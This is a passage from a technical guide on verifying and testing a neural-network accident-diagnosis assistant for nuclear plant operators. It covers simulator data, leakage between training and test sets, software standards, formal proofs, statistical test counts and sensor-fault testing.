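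| The crew can work without the assistant. | With the screen dark, crews isolate a ruptured steam generator within the time that the safety analysis assumes. | Put crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a computer model of the whole plant. |

The second requirement also determines how many test runs are needed. If the true error rate were 1 in 200, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent runs would be 0.995 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at about 600 runs. The owner therefore needs about 600 tube-rupture runs with no such error to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200. If one such error occurs, the owner needs about 950 runs.

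The IAEA report adds that the goal used in training has to match the real task. Standard training penalises all wrong labels equally, so mistaking a tube rupture for a small leak carries the same penalty as mistaking an ordinary trip for a failed pump. Developers can penalise the dangerous error more heavily. The report warns that improving performance on one class often worsens it on others, so a limit on missed ruptures needs to be paired with a limit on false rupture diagnoses.

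### The operating envelope

That requirement applies inside the operating envelope, which is the stated range of plant states, signals and tasks for which the owner claims that the system works. For the example assistant, the reactor must be starting up or producing power when it trips, at 2 to 100 per cent of full power. Only one of the eight events must have occurred, within a stated range of severity, and at most one of the 40 signals may have failed. Shutdown states are outside the envelope because the control rods are already in, and no trip would start the assistant.

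A coverage table compares this claim with the data behind it. The cells below show the number of simulated runs, each covering one complete event, and the last column shows how many runs in that row include a failed signal. All the figures are invented.

| Event | Severity | 80–100% power | 15–80% power | 2–15% power | Runs with one failed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated trip | – | 300 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
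| Small coolant leak | Hole of 1–10 cm | 400 | 300 | 40 | 200 |
| Large coolant leak | Over 10 cm, up to a full pipe break | 300 | 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Half a tube's flow to two tubes | 400 | 300 | 40 | 200 |
| Steam line break | 5–100% of the pipe's area | 300 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Loss of feedwater | Half to all of the flow | 300 | 200 | Outside | 120 |
| Loss of off-site power | Complete | 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
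| Failed reactor coolant pump | One pump | 200 | 150 | 100 | 110 |

"Outside" marks conditions that the owner has chosen to exclude from the claim. In this fictional plant, different pumps feed the steam generators below 15 per cent power, and the owner makes no claim there. A zero means that the claim covers the condition but no simulations have been run to support it. For example, the owner claims that the assistant recognises a large leak at low power but has never simulated one. The zero for loss of off-site power may be a more serious gap, because instruments are more likely to fail when power is lost. The owner can either run the missing simulations or narrow the claim.

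The number of combinations grows quickly as the table gets finer. Eight events at three power levels and five severities make 120 combinations. Allowing for all signals healthy or any one of 40 failed raises this to 4,920, which is few enough to run on a simulator. Two signals can fail together in 780 ways, which would add another 93,600 combinations. An owner who wants to claim tolerance of two failures has to test a sample of these and justify how it was chosen.

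Published research often covers only a small part of the operating envelope. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used a simulator of the Chinese CPR1000 reactor, with every run at 100 per cent power. It covered steady operation and three types of accident, each at 20 break sizes, and every fault was in the same coolant loop, one of the plant's three. Good results from these runs would not show that the method can diagnose a leak in another loop at 30 per cent power.

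According to Shin, Cho and colleagues, in *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, most diagnosis studies have considered one abnormal event at a time because the training data are easier to obtain. Safety analyses, however, commonly assume that off-site power fails along with a large pipe break. The example assistant can name only one event, so its operating envelope excludes this combination, and the crew's training has to cover this limit.

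The operating envelope is also specific to one plant. Before an owner reuses the assistant at a sister unit, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise checking the conditions that bounded its training. Inputs can fall outside the envelope even at the original unit. Wang, Lin and Dinh have shown in case studies that software can recognise data unlike a reactor model's training set, given suitable methods and thresholds. Off-nominal testing covers what the assistant should do with such inputs.

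### Data for events that hardly ever happen

A US reactor has an unplanned trip less than once a year on average. Plants worldwide have had roughly a dozen major steam generator tube ruptures since the 1970s, and no commercial plant has had a full break of a main coolant pipe. The assistant can therefore learn from plant records what an ordinary trip looks like, but very little about the events it is meant to recognise.

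Developers turn to simulators, which divide the plant's pipes and vessels into many small volumes and calculate how mass, energy and momentum move between them in each short time step. An engineer chooses a starting power, simulates a hole of a chosen size and records the 40 signals. The detailed codes used for safety analysis can be slow, and *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) identifies their run time as a bottleneck for real-time operator support. Researchers get around this by training a faster model to imitate the code. Training data produced by such a model would contain its errors as well as the code's.

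This dependence on simulation conflicts with the IAEA report's advice on testing. The report ranks field data, measured in the working plant, above laboratory measurements and says it is essential that field data form the main part of the final test. It describes artificial data, including simulator output, as fine for early development but not ideal for testing. A developer who has only artificial data needs a stronger justification and reasonable assurance that the model is not relying on artifacts of the simulation. Every developer has only artificial data for large coolant leaks, so the size of the difference between simulator and plant becomes part of the evidence.

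#### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated pressure readings lack the errors of a real transmitter, which adds noise, responds late and drifts out of calibration over months. A network trained only on clean signals can treat a small fluctuation as meaningful. Developers can add artificial noise, but they have to base it on the plant's own instruments.

A nuclear plant changes over time, but its simulator stays as engineers last set it. Deposits build up on steam generator tubes, pumps wear, and the fuel's behaviour changes between refuellings. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes one remedy from work based on a small reactor at Idaho State University. The researchers tracked the error between measured and synthetic data, and regenerated the synthetic data when the error grew. The same comparison can reveal drift after deployment.

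Scripted runs also leave out any operator action in the first two minutes. In a real tube rupture, an operator who sees the water level falling may start another pump or trip the reactor by hand before the automatic system does, so the same event produces different data.

Finally, the reliability of the simulator's physics depends on the experiments that support it. Engineers check the simulator's codes against past plant events and test rigs, many of them smaller than a reactor. A boiling mixture of steam and water in a damaged core is much harder to calculate than water in an intact pipe. The operating envelope should include only conditions for which the codes have been validated, even though the simulator will still produce plausible numbers outside them.

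#### Measuring the gap

The most direct measurement uses recorded trips. Engineers set the simulator to the plant's state just before a trip, run it and compare the 40 signals second by second. Suppose the recorded pressure in the reactor circuit falls by 1.5 megapascals in the first minute and the simulated pressure by 1.2. Whether that difference matters depends on how it affects the assistant's output, so the engineers feed the assistant both records. If it gives an uncomplicated trip 0.95 on the simulated record and 0.91 on the real one, the difference is harmless. If it gives 0.74 on the real one, which is below the 0.80 threshold, the assistant will abstain in the plant on an event that it recognises in the simulator.

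When no records of an event exist, researchers use a simulator in place of the plant. Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, built three physics models that behave differently. They trained a coolant-leak detector on labelled runs from the first model and treated the other two as real plants, which supplied only normal-operation data for training. With domain adaptation, a family of methods that bring data from two sources into a common form, the detector could still find leaks in the other two models. This is encouraging because the owner of a real plant has plenty of data from normal operation but none from accidents.

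*Event diagnosis method for a nuclear power plant using meta-learning* (2024) took a similar approach, using trends. The method assumes that a signal's absolute value may differ between a simulator and a plant, but that its direction of change will be the same. The researchers trained the model on a simulator of a 990-megawatt Westinghouse reactor and tested it on simulators of the Korean APR1400, where it got all 117 scenarios right. By the arithmetic used above, that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 2.5 per cent. The IAEA report cautions that perfect scores usually indicate a test set that is too limited or too similar to the training data. Testing on a different reactor type partly addresses that concern, but both training and testing used simulators, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can be sure a simulator-trained model will work in an actual plant.

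Real plant measurements often lack known answers to check a model against. *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data* describes models trained on simulated disturbances in a reactor core and then adapted to measurements from two reactors. Those measurements had no labels showing whether a disturbance was present, so nobody could count the correct diagnoses.

Another option is to add artificial faults to a real recording. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) trained a model on ten recordings of normal operation, each about an hour and a half long. For testing, the researchers took 300 seconds of real data and added a slow drift to one sensor, a spike to one sensor, or spikes to all four. This method keeps the real noise and suits instrument faults, but a tube rupture can't be added by hand because it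 changes dozens of signals at once in ways that only a plant model can calculate.

None of this evidence measures the gap between simulator and operating plant in a serious accident. Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, warn that differences between simulator and plant variables may degrade diagnosis, and no one can confidently say more than that. An owner can show that the assistant handles real ordinary trips and tolerates a change of simulator. The safety case should present any claim beyond these two as inference.

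### Keeping track of the data

Because so much depends on simulated data, a reviewer will want to know where every run came from. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and developers worked through a hypothetical AI monitoring system. The participants called data assurance critical to any safety case involving AI, and asked for representative, well-governed data rather than whatever data was available.

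For each simulated run, the record should include the version of the simulator and of its plant model, the starting power, the age of the fuel, the size, location and time of the fault, any added noise, and every later change to the data. If the plant replaces its steam generators, the owner can then find and withdraw the runs that simulated the old ones.

The engineer who inserts a fault knows what it is, but the team still needs a rule on whether the label gives the first cause or the most visible effect, because a fault such as a loss of off-site power also stops the reactor coolant pumps. The team also has to decide beforehand whether confusing small and large leaks counts as an error when the hole is close to the 10-centimetre line between them. Holes of 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres produce almost identical signals but have different labels.

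The record must also show what each run was used for. Developers use training data to set the network's weights and a second set to choose its design and settings, such as the 0.80 threshold. They keep a third set for the final test. Machine-learning engineers call the second set "validation data", but "tuning data" is clearer because this set has little to do with validating a control room system.

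### How leakage inflates a score

The test set must be independent of the training and validation sets. Otherwise, information about the test cases can slip into training, a problem known as leakage, and make the model look better than it is. Leakage happens easily with simulated runs.

Suppose the developers want more training examples, so they cut two-minute windows from each run, starting at every second from 0 to 60 seconds after the trip. Each run yields 61 windows, and neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 seconds. The developers then shuffle all the windows and set aside a fifth for testing. A typical test window has two neighbours, each with an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set, so there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is. Nearly every test window is therefore the same as a training window except for a one-second shift, and the network can score well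 by memorising runs without learning to recognise events.

The remedy is to divide the runs between training and test sets before cutting them into windows. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) does this for electricity grids, keeping all windows from one simulated episode on the same side of the split.

Holding out whole runs for testing may not be enough. If the training set contains tube ruptures at 60 per cent power with flows of 1.0 and 1.2 tubes, a test run at 1.1 is close to a copy. A stricter test holds out a whole scenario family, such as every tube rupture between 40 and 60 per cent power or every rupture in steam generator B, to show how the assistant performs in conditions absent from its training data. This test can underestimate the performance of the finished product, which will have been trained on that family, so a careful developer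 reports the results of both tests.

The way data are split into training and test sets can change a model's score a lot or very little. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) measured this effect on data about cyberattacks on power grids. When rows were split at random, 45.8 per cent of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole files instead, with nothing else changed, lowered the same model's score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over all classes. On two simulated grids without near-copies, holding out whole days lowered the score by only 0.009 and 0.026.

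*Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) also found a small effect. The score of its best method for classifying shocks in simulated networks fell from 0.960 to 0.945 when the test used starting conditions absent from training. This drop may slightly overstate the effect of leakage, because the stricter split also left fewer distinct trajectories for training.

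The same difficulty is more severe in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which trained one fault-diagnosis network under three different splits. With whole blocks of data held out, the network's score ranged from 20 to 60 per cent depending on the random seed, with a mean of 30. The paper attributes this variation to scarce data, since there were only 44 blocks. A low score on held-out blocks can therefore mean that the random split inflated the model's score, that the model had too little data to learn from, or both.

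These measurements come from outside nuclear power, so the 0.31 can't be assumed to hold for a reactor. They do suggest that near-copies account for much of the damage, and a developer can look for those by measuring how far each test run is from the closest training run. Leakage can also mislead a team about which design to choose. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes researchers who re-split two road-mapping datasets so that training and testing used different places. Performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best no longer looked reliable.

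A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developers try ten versions of the assistant and keep the one with the best test score, they have used the test runs for tuning. A separate team should hold the final test runs and release only the result, and a retrained version needs new runs.

The example assistant has too few tube ruptures for this. The coverage table contains 740, so holding out a fifth leaves 148 for the final test, but about 600 are needed to meet the requirement of 1 in 200. Only eight of the 148 would be at low power, and eight correct answers are compatible with an error rate of 31 per cent. The owner can simulate more ruptures, but 600 that differ only minutely in break size would provide little more evidence than one. The owner has to vary the power, fuel age, location, instrument faults and operator actions in the new runs, or claim less for the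 assistant.

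## Verifying the software and the trained model

More simulated runs would test the network's answers, but the network is only one part of the assistant. Ordinary code collects the 40 signals, converts their units, passes them to the network, applies the 0.80 threshold and draws the screen. If that code swaps two signals, even a perfect network will give wrong diagnoses. Engineers have long experience verifying this kind of code, and a reviewer will expect them to finish that work before anyone debates the network.

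### Checking the ordinary code

Engineers number each requirement and trace it through the design, the code and the tests. Suppose requirement 12 reads "the assistant abstains unless one event scores at least 0.80". Engineers trace it to the part of the design that handles abstention, then to the lines of code that compare the highest score with 0.80, and finally to tests that use scores of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. They also trace from the code back to the requirements. Code that matches no requirement may be left over from an experiment, and someone has to justify or delete it.

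People who did not write the code then review it. Unit tests check small pieces separately, such as the function that converts pressure from bar to megapascals. Integration tests check that the pieces work together. For example, a tester can send a recorded trip through the data link and time the answer, then cut the link halfway through to check that the screen shows a fault instead of an old diagnosis.

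Configuration control means recording which versions belong together and blocking unapproved changes. A trained model adds items to that record. The example assistant's weights are in one file, and the averages that the code uses to scale each signal are in another. If a technician installs new weights with the old scaling file, the program will run without an error message and misread every signal.

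### Which standards apply

Four standards cover most of this work, two from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and two from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Standard | Software it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 | Software of any kind, graded by four integrity levels. US nuclear safety systems get the highest. | Verification and validation tasks at every stage of the software's life. Higher levels need more tasks and more independent reviewers. |
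| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Programmable devices in nuclear safety systems | Self-diagnosis, independence between channels, reliability, simplicity and defences against common-cause failure |
| IEC 60880 | Category A functions, such as the reactor trip | Strict rules for each stage from requirements to operation, and for software tools and bought-in software |
| IEC 62138 | Category B and C functions | Similar stages with lighter rules, lightest for category C |

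IEEE (2016) wrote 7-4.3.2 as a supplement to IEEE 603, its general standard for safety systems. IEC (2006) published the current edition of 60880, and a revision produced jointly with IEEE had reached its final draft in January 2026. In describing the revision, IEC (2026) notes that the most important function a system performs determines the requirements for the whole system. The example assistant's code would have to meet 60880 if an owner ran the assistant on a computer that also performed a category A function, but running it on a separate computer would avoid this requirement.

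Binding US rules take precedence over these standards. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires a quality assurance programme for safety-related equipment. According to older NRC guidance, this includes measures to check that a design is adequate, for instance by testing. Another rule makes the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 legally binding, and NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes to incorporate the latest edition. NRC's regulatory guide *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 with some exceptions, and a 2023 NRC guide does the same for the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2. A company may use another method if it can justify it.

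For a non-safety-related display like the example assistant, these US requirements serve mostly as a model. The owner could apply IEEE 1012 at one of its lower levels. Outside the US, IEC 62138 would apply if the regulator placed the assistant in category C.

When NRC staff review a digital safety system, they examine the design and the process that produced it, but do not repeat the design work. They may also audit a "thread" by following one requirement through to its test. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, takes a similar view in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022). It wants evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff, because testing the finished code is not enough. The task force states that its positions continue to apply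 to AI and machine learning, though they are not binding and mainly address safety systems. The NRC is not a member, but it republished the document in May 2026 as a technical reference for its own future guidance (Birla, 2026, *An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors*).

### Where line-by-line checking stops

If the assistant's network has one hidden layer of 64 nodes between its 4,800 inputs and eight outputs, it contains 307,784 learned numbers, but about 20 lines of code can run it. A reviewer could check those lines in an afternoon without learning whether the assistant can tell a tube rupture from a small leak, because that depends on the learned numbers.

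Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, fails for the same reason. Testers of ordinary code try to run every line and branch at least once. A single input runs every line of the network's code, so one test achieves 100 per cent coverage but shows almost nothing.

Changing the network also requires more retesting than changing ordinary code. An engineer who corrects the pressure conversion can find every function that uses it and repeat only the tests for those functions. Retraining alters nearly all of the network's 307,784 numbers, and most of them can affect all eight scores, so the team has to repeat every test of the network's behaviour.

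An owner can still trace a requirement to the data. For example, the owner can link the limit of 1 missed rupture in 200 to the simulated ruptures in the training set, the version of the network trained on them, and the runs that tested that version. These links show a reviewer how the team addressed the requirement, but not which part of the network meets it.

Standards bodies have done little so far to fill this gap. IEC's 2023 technical report on nuclear AI has a short clause on verification and validation but sets no requirements. IEC's later *New Work Item Proposal* would create a specification on making nuclear AI explainable, but its scope excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety. The specification could therefore cover the example assistant if it falls outside the safety categories, but not if it is in category C. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC thought AI-specific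 standards for the nuclear field were unlikely to arrive soon enough to help regulators.

Safety engineers usually want software whose running time they can predict, and a network meets this requirement unusually well. The example network performs the same 307,712 multiplications for every diagnosis and has no loop that might run too long on an odd input.

### What engineers can check in a trained model

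Another team should be able to repeat the training, so the developers have to record the training data, the order in which they were fed to the network, the random starting weights and the version of every software library. Even then, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the second network may not match the first exactly. Differences between networks can also reveal gaps in the training data. If ten networks with different starting weights all score 99 per cent overall but give different answers for ruptures at low power, the data do not determine the answer in those cases, and the owner should not rely on whichever network was trained first.

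After training, the developers freeze the weights. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that evidence of good performance can quickly become obsolete if a system keeps learning in use, and freezing avoids this. At every start-up, the plant's computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights file to confirm that it is unchanged. Freezing also lets engineers check that the same input gives the same output, as Bye suggests for machine learning. They can replay a thousand inputs on the development computer and the plant's computer and compare the results. A rounding difference that turns 0.8001 into 0.7999 matters because the assistant will then name an event on one machine and abstain on the other.

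Testers can use known physics to check the network without knowing the correct label for a recording. If a tester raises the steam-line radiation in a recording of a tube rupture, the network's score for a rupture should not fall. In a plant with identical coolant loops, swapping all the signals of loops A and B should not change the event the network names. Such tests work on both real plant recordings and simulated ones. A failure reveals a fault that an average score could hide, but passing does not prove that the network has learned the physics.

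### Proving that a small change cannot alter the answer

These tests sample inputs one at a time, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input within a stated range.

A toy network shows how this works. It has two scaled signals, *x* and *y*, and two hidden nodes, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, 2*x* − *y*). The margin *m* = *a* − *b* is positive when a tube rupture scores higher than a small leak. In one simulated rupture, *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.8, so *m* is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. The owner wants to prove that *m* stays positive even if each signal is wrong by up to 0.1.

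The quickest method passes ranges of values through the network. Since *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so does *a*. The quantity 2*x* − *y* lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so *b* lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest *a* minus the highest *b* is −0.1, so the proof fails. But this calculation is too pessimistic, because it combines the *a* for *x* = 0.4 with the *b* for *x* = 0.6, and *x* cannot have both values at once.

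Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If 2*x* − *y* is zero or less, *b* is zero and *m* equals *x*, which is at least 0.4. If 2*x* − *y* is positive, *m* = *x* − (2*x* − *y*) = *y* − *x*, which is at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so no error of up to 0.1 in either signal can put the small leak ahead.

Every hidden node that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 64 such nodes, there are up to 2^64 cases, or about 18 billion billion. Verification programs avoid most of these by calculating tighter ranges and splitting into cases only where necessary, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially.

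In 2017, in a well-known early success, researchers proved properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of its networks had five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, and some proofs took hours. Later programs have proved properties of image classifiers with tens of thousands of nodes, and of some with millions of weights when the permitted change to the input was very small. The limit depends on the network's size, its design and the range of inputs. Such proofs should be feasible for a network with 64 hidden nodes, but they are far beyond current methods for large language models, which have billions of weights.

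The owner can make the proof easier by describing errors realistically. A transmitter that has drifted out of calibration shifts all 120 of its readings by about the same amount, so the proof needs only one unknown error for each of the 40 signals instead of 4,800. The abstention threshold also helps, because the assistant displays "small coolant leak" only if the probability of that event reaches 0.80, which leaves at most 0.20 for a tube rupture. The leak's raw score must then exceed the rupture's by at least ln 4, or about 1.39. To rule out displaying a leak during a tube rupture, the owner only has to prove that the difference stays below 1.39.

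A proof of this kind does not show that the original answer was right. If the simulator misrepresents a rupture, the owner may prove that the network consistently gives the wrong diagnosis. Each proof also covers only a small region around one run, so proofs for 600 runs leave nearly all of the operating envelope uncovered. Readings from a sensor that has failed to zero fall outside any region of small errors, as do readings from an event that was not in the training data.

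### How many clean tests support a failure rate

Testing cannot cover the whole envelope either, but it can support a statement about how often the assistant fails. The 600 rupture runs needed for an error rate of 1 in 200 are one case of a general formula. For any failure rate *p*, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free runs needed for 95 per cent confidence:

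*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is close to 3 divided by *p*. The last column below assumes two minutes of plant time per run.

| Failure rate to be supported | Runs without a failure | Simulated plant time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 49 | 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.2 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 11.4 years |

The first and last rows quantify Bye's contrast between an AI engineer's 94 per cent accuracy and the failure rates of nuclear process control. The two failure rates differ by a factor of 60,000, and the amount of testing required differs by roughly the same factor. The main obstacle is that all 3 million runs have to pass. If one fails and the developers retrain the network, they have to start the count again because the network is new. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since 100 simulators running at normal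 speed could finish 3 million runs in about six weeks.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which simulated runs seldom are. Suppose a team tests 30 kinds of rupture and varies the break size slightly to make 100 runs of each. If the network always gets all 100 runs of a kind right or all 100 wrong, the 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent results. They then support a failure rate of about 1 in 10, although the formula would give 1 in 1,000 if all 3,000 runs were counted as independent.

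The runs must also represent real use. If 1 real trip in 1,000 is a tube rupture, a representative sample of 2,995 trips will contain about three ruptures. A network that missed half of all ruptures would fail on only 1 trip in 2,000 and could easily pass. The owner therefore needs a separate claim for each event type, with runs that reflect how that event would occur in the plant. For most accidents, nobody has the records needed to work out the right mixture of break sizes, power levels and instrument faults.

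More runs cannot remove doubts about the simulator. If experts estimate a 2 per cent chance that it misrepresents ruptures badly enough to cause errors in the network's output, 3 million error-free runs on the same simulator will not change that estimate.

### The dispute over a failure probability

In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method can quantify an AI component's failure probability, which may seem to conflict with this arithmetic. They went further and wrote that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. Bye is more optimistic, at least about the confined machine-learning controller he describes. The NRC defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are, and he thinks confinement and testing can answer the first two questions.

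The regulators' reasons do not all apply equally to the example assistant. The regulators point out that many AI systems change as they learn, but the assistant's weights are frozen. They also argue that complex systems have too many internal states to test. The assistant keeps no memory from one trip to the next, which makes testing somewhat easier, but the number of possible inputs is still enormous.

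The concern that nobody can clearly relate an AI system's output to its inputs is the hardest to answer. An engineer who reads a conventional rule can argue that it treats every pressure below 10 megapascals alike, so a test at 9 also supports the answer at 8. Nobody can assume this about a neural network, so each passed test provides little evidence about nearby inputs unless a formal proof connects them. British practice accepts statistical testing as part of the case for conventional protection software, but there it supplements knowledge of the design that engineers do not have for a network.

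Researchers have proposed dividing the operating envelope into regions. For each region, they estimate the share of real events that would fall there and how often the network would err, multiply the two, and add up the results. Suppose 90 per cent of ruptures would occur at high power, where 2,995 clean runs support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The other 10 per cent would occur at low power, where 59 clean runs support only 1 in 20. The total is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about 1 in 170. Nearly all of it comes from the region with few tests, so the owner can see where to focus effort. But the result depends on the assumed 90 and 10 per cent being accurate, and the runs within each region still have to be independent.

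An owner can reasonably report that the assistant's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 for a stated set of simulated conditions. To call that figure the probability of failure in the plant, the owner would also need evidence about the simulator and the mix of real events, and that evidence does not exist for rare accidents. The regulators' statement is therefore too broad as a claim about statistics, but it is sound advice for anyone who wants to use such a number in a plant's risk analysis.

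### Language models

The example assistant has only nine possible results, including abstention, so an engineer could write a fixed sentence explaining each one and verify all nine by reading them. Using a language model for the explanations is worth considering only if the crew needs to ask questions that nobody wrote down in advance, and allowing such questions makes the model hard to verify.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each word fragment partly at random. Developers can make it always pick the most probable fragment, but small differences may remain on a shared server, where the processor may group requests differently and round the numbers differently. If two fragments are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A slight change in the operator's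 wording can have the same effect. Testers therefore have to repeat each question and try several phrasings.

Conventional code can catch some invented statements. If the model cites a procedure step, a program can check that the step exists in the current revision and that the quotation matches it exactly. This check does not test whether the step suits the event, so a genuine step from the small-leak procedure would pass even if a steam generator tube had broken.

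A longer answer is also more likely to contain an error. If each statement is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 20 statements is entirely right only 82 per cent of the time. The test-count formula still works once the team has defined what counts as a failure, but a person usually has to judge each answer. At five minutes each, grading 2,995 answers takes about 250 hours, and the graders will also make mistakes.

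The definition of failure depends on how the model is used. Bye asks whether a language model should help operators explore possible causes or present a final diagnosis. One wrong suggestion in a list of five may be tolerable if the list also includes the true cause, but a wrong final diagnosis is an error.

Many companies use language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier may change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, and earlier tests then no longer describe the product in use. Bought-in software poses a milder form of this problem for nuclear engineers, and *EN 60880* (2009), the European edition of IEC 60880, has a clause on qualifying existing software developed by others. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software adds that such software may need convincing operating experience to support it. That experience is weak evidence if the version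 changes every few months. A plant owner can keep a fixed copy of the model on the plant's own computers, or get a contract that guarantees notice of changes and continued access to the tested version. Either way, the configuration record has to include the model, its instructions, the settings that control randomness and the collection of documents it searches, and the owner has to repeat the tests if any of these changes.

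## Testing behaviour under off-nominal conditions

An off-nominal condition is any plant or instrument state outside normal operation. The example assistant runs only after a trip, so it always works in one. Most of the tests so far use clean runs of events it was built to recognize, but after a real trip, a sensor may have failed, two faults may have occurred together, or the event may be one that nobody simulated. Testers have to decide in which of these conditions the assistant should give a diagnosis and in which it should abstain.

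| Off-nominal condition | Test for the example assistant | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor is noisy, drifting, stuck or missing | Corrupt each of the 40 signals in turn, in runs of all eight events | The right event or an abstention |
| Several faults occur at once | Simulate a large leak together with a loss of off-site power | An abstention, because the operating envelope allows only one event |
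| A known event has an untrained severity or timing | Simulate a rupture of three tubes, or a leak that starts ten minutes before the trip | The right event or an abstention |
| The event type is new to the network | Simulate a slow dilution of the boron that absorbs neutrons in the coolant | An abstention |
| The crew's actions change the event | Start a pump or close a valve during the two minutes | The same event as without the action, or an abstention |
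| Someone has altered the data on purpose | Let a security team change the data on an isolated copy of the system | An alarm, an abstention, or a conflict that the crew can see on independent instruments |

No nuclear rule prescribes this list of tests, which follows ordinary engineering practice. Most methods for recognising unfamiliar input are still at the research stage. The team should fill in the last column before running any tests. Otherwise, if a large leak coincides with a loss of power and the assistant identifies only the leak, somebody will be tempted to count the half-correct answer as a pass.

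### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In the 1979 accident, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor circuit under pressure, opened and then stuck open. The panel indicated that the valve had closed, because its lamp showed only whether the control system was sending power to open it. When the power stopped, the lamp went out. Choi and Lee (2020), in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, describe this as the sensor fault that misled the operators, but strictly the indicator had not failed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) classes it as a design failure, because the equipment showed neither the valve's position nor the amount of coolant left.

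The misleading signal was steady, within its range and what the operators expected to see. Checking each signal separately would not have flagged it, and a second lamp wired to the same command would have shown the same thing. Only other measurements, such as the high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve, contradicted it.

An owner of the example assistant therefore has to find out what each of the 40 signals physically measures. A simulator calculates the true position of every valve. If developers train the network on that position but the plant supplies only the command sent to the valve, the network will rely on a measurement that the plant does not have. Testers can check for this mistake by simulating a valve that sticks open while its signal reads "closed".

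### Injecting sensor faults

Fault injection means putting a known fault into a test on purpose. Testers can often inject sensor faults by editing a finished recording. They add random noise, add a steadily growing error to imitate drift, repeat one value to imitate a stuck sensor, or delete readings. Corrupting each of the 40 signals in five ways, in 20 runs of each of the eight events, produces 32,000 test runs, which a small network can process in minutes.

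Editing a recording to imitate a sensor fault is realistic only if nothing else in the plant uses the signal. A level sensor that reads too low may feed a controller, which will then pump in water that the plant does not need. Pressures and flows will change as well, so testers have to inject that fault in the simulator.

Choi and Lee measured how much one faulty sensor reduces the accuracy of AI accident diagnosis. They trained a recurrent network, a type that processes measurements in time order, on runs from a compact simulator of a 940-megawatt Westinghouse reactor. The network used 41 signals over 900 seconds to classify each run as one of nine accident types. With healthy sensors, it diagnosed all 453 test runs correctly. They then introduced a fault in one sensor at a time, starting one second into the run. The sensor's reading drifted up or down at one of two speeds, or stuck at zero.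 Across seven sensors, the share of correct diagnoses fell to 82.71 per cent. This was a strict test, because a diagnosis counted as correct only if the true accident kept the highest score from 200 seconds until the end of the run.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on which sensor was faulty. The network got 93.47 per cent of runs right with a faulty water-level reading from the reactor vessel, but 60.04 per cent with a faulty radiation reading from the steam side, because that reading distinguishes a tube rupture from other leaks. A radiation monitor stuck at zero is as misleading as the lamp at Three Mile Island, since zero is also its correct reading when no tube is leaking.

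Missed tube ruptures explain only a small part of that drop. Tube ruptures made up 36 of the 453 runs, and each run was tested with five faults, so they can account for at most 180 of the roughly 905 failures. In the other failures, the network misjudged a different accident, probably because false radiation readings made it look like a tube rupture.

The researchers next removed the faulty signal and estimated its value from the remaining ones. One method brought the score back to 100 per cent and took about nine seconds. A quicker method, which lets the influence of the missing signal fade, reached 96.75 per cent. Both depend on finding the faulty sensor first, which took the team's earlier detector 140 seconds on average, longer than the 120 seconds for which the example assistant reads the plant. Choi and Lee note that they did not test simultaneous sensor faults or operator actions.

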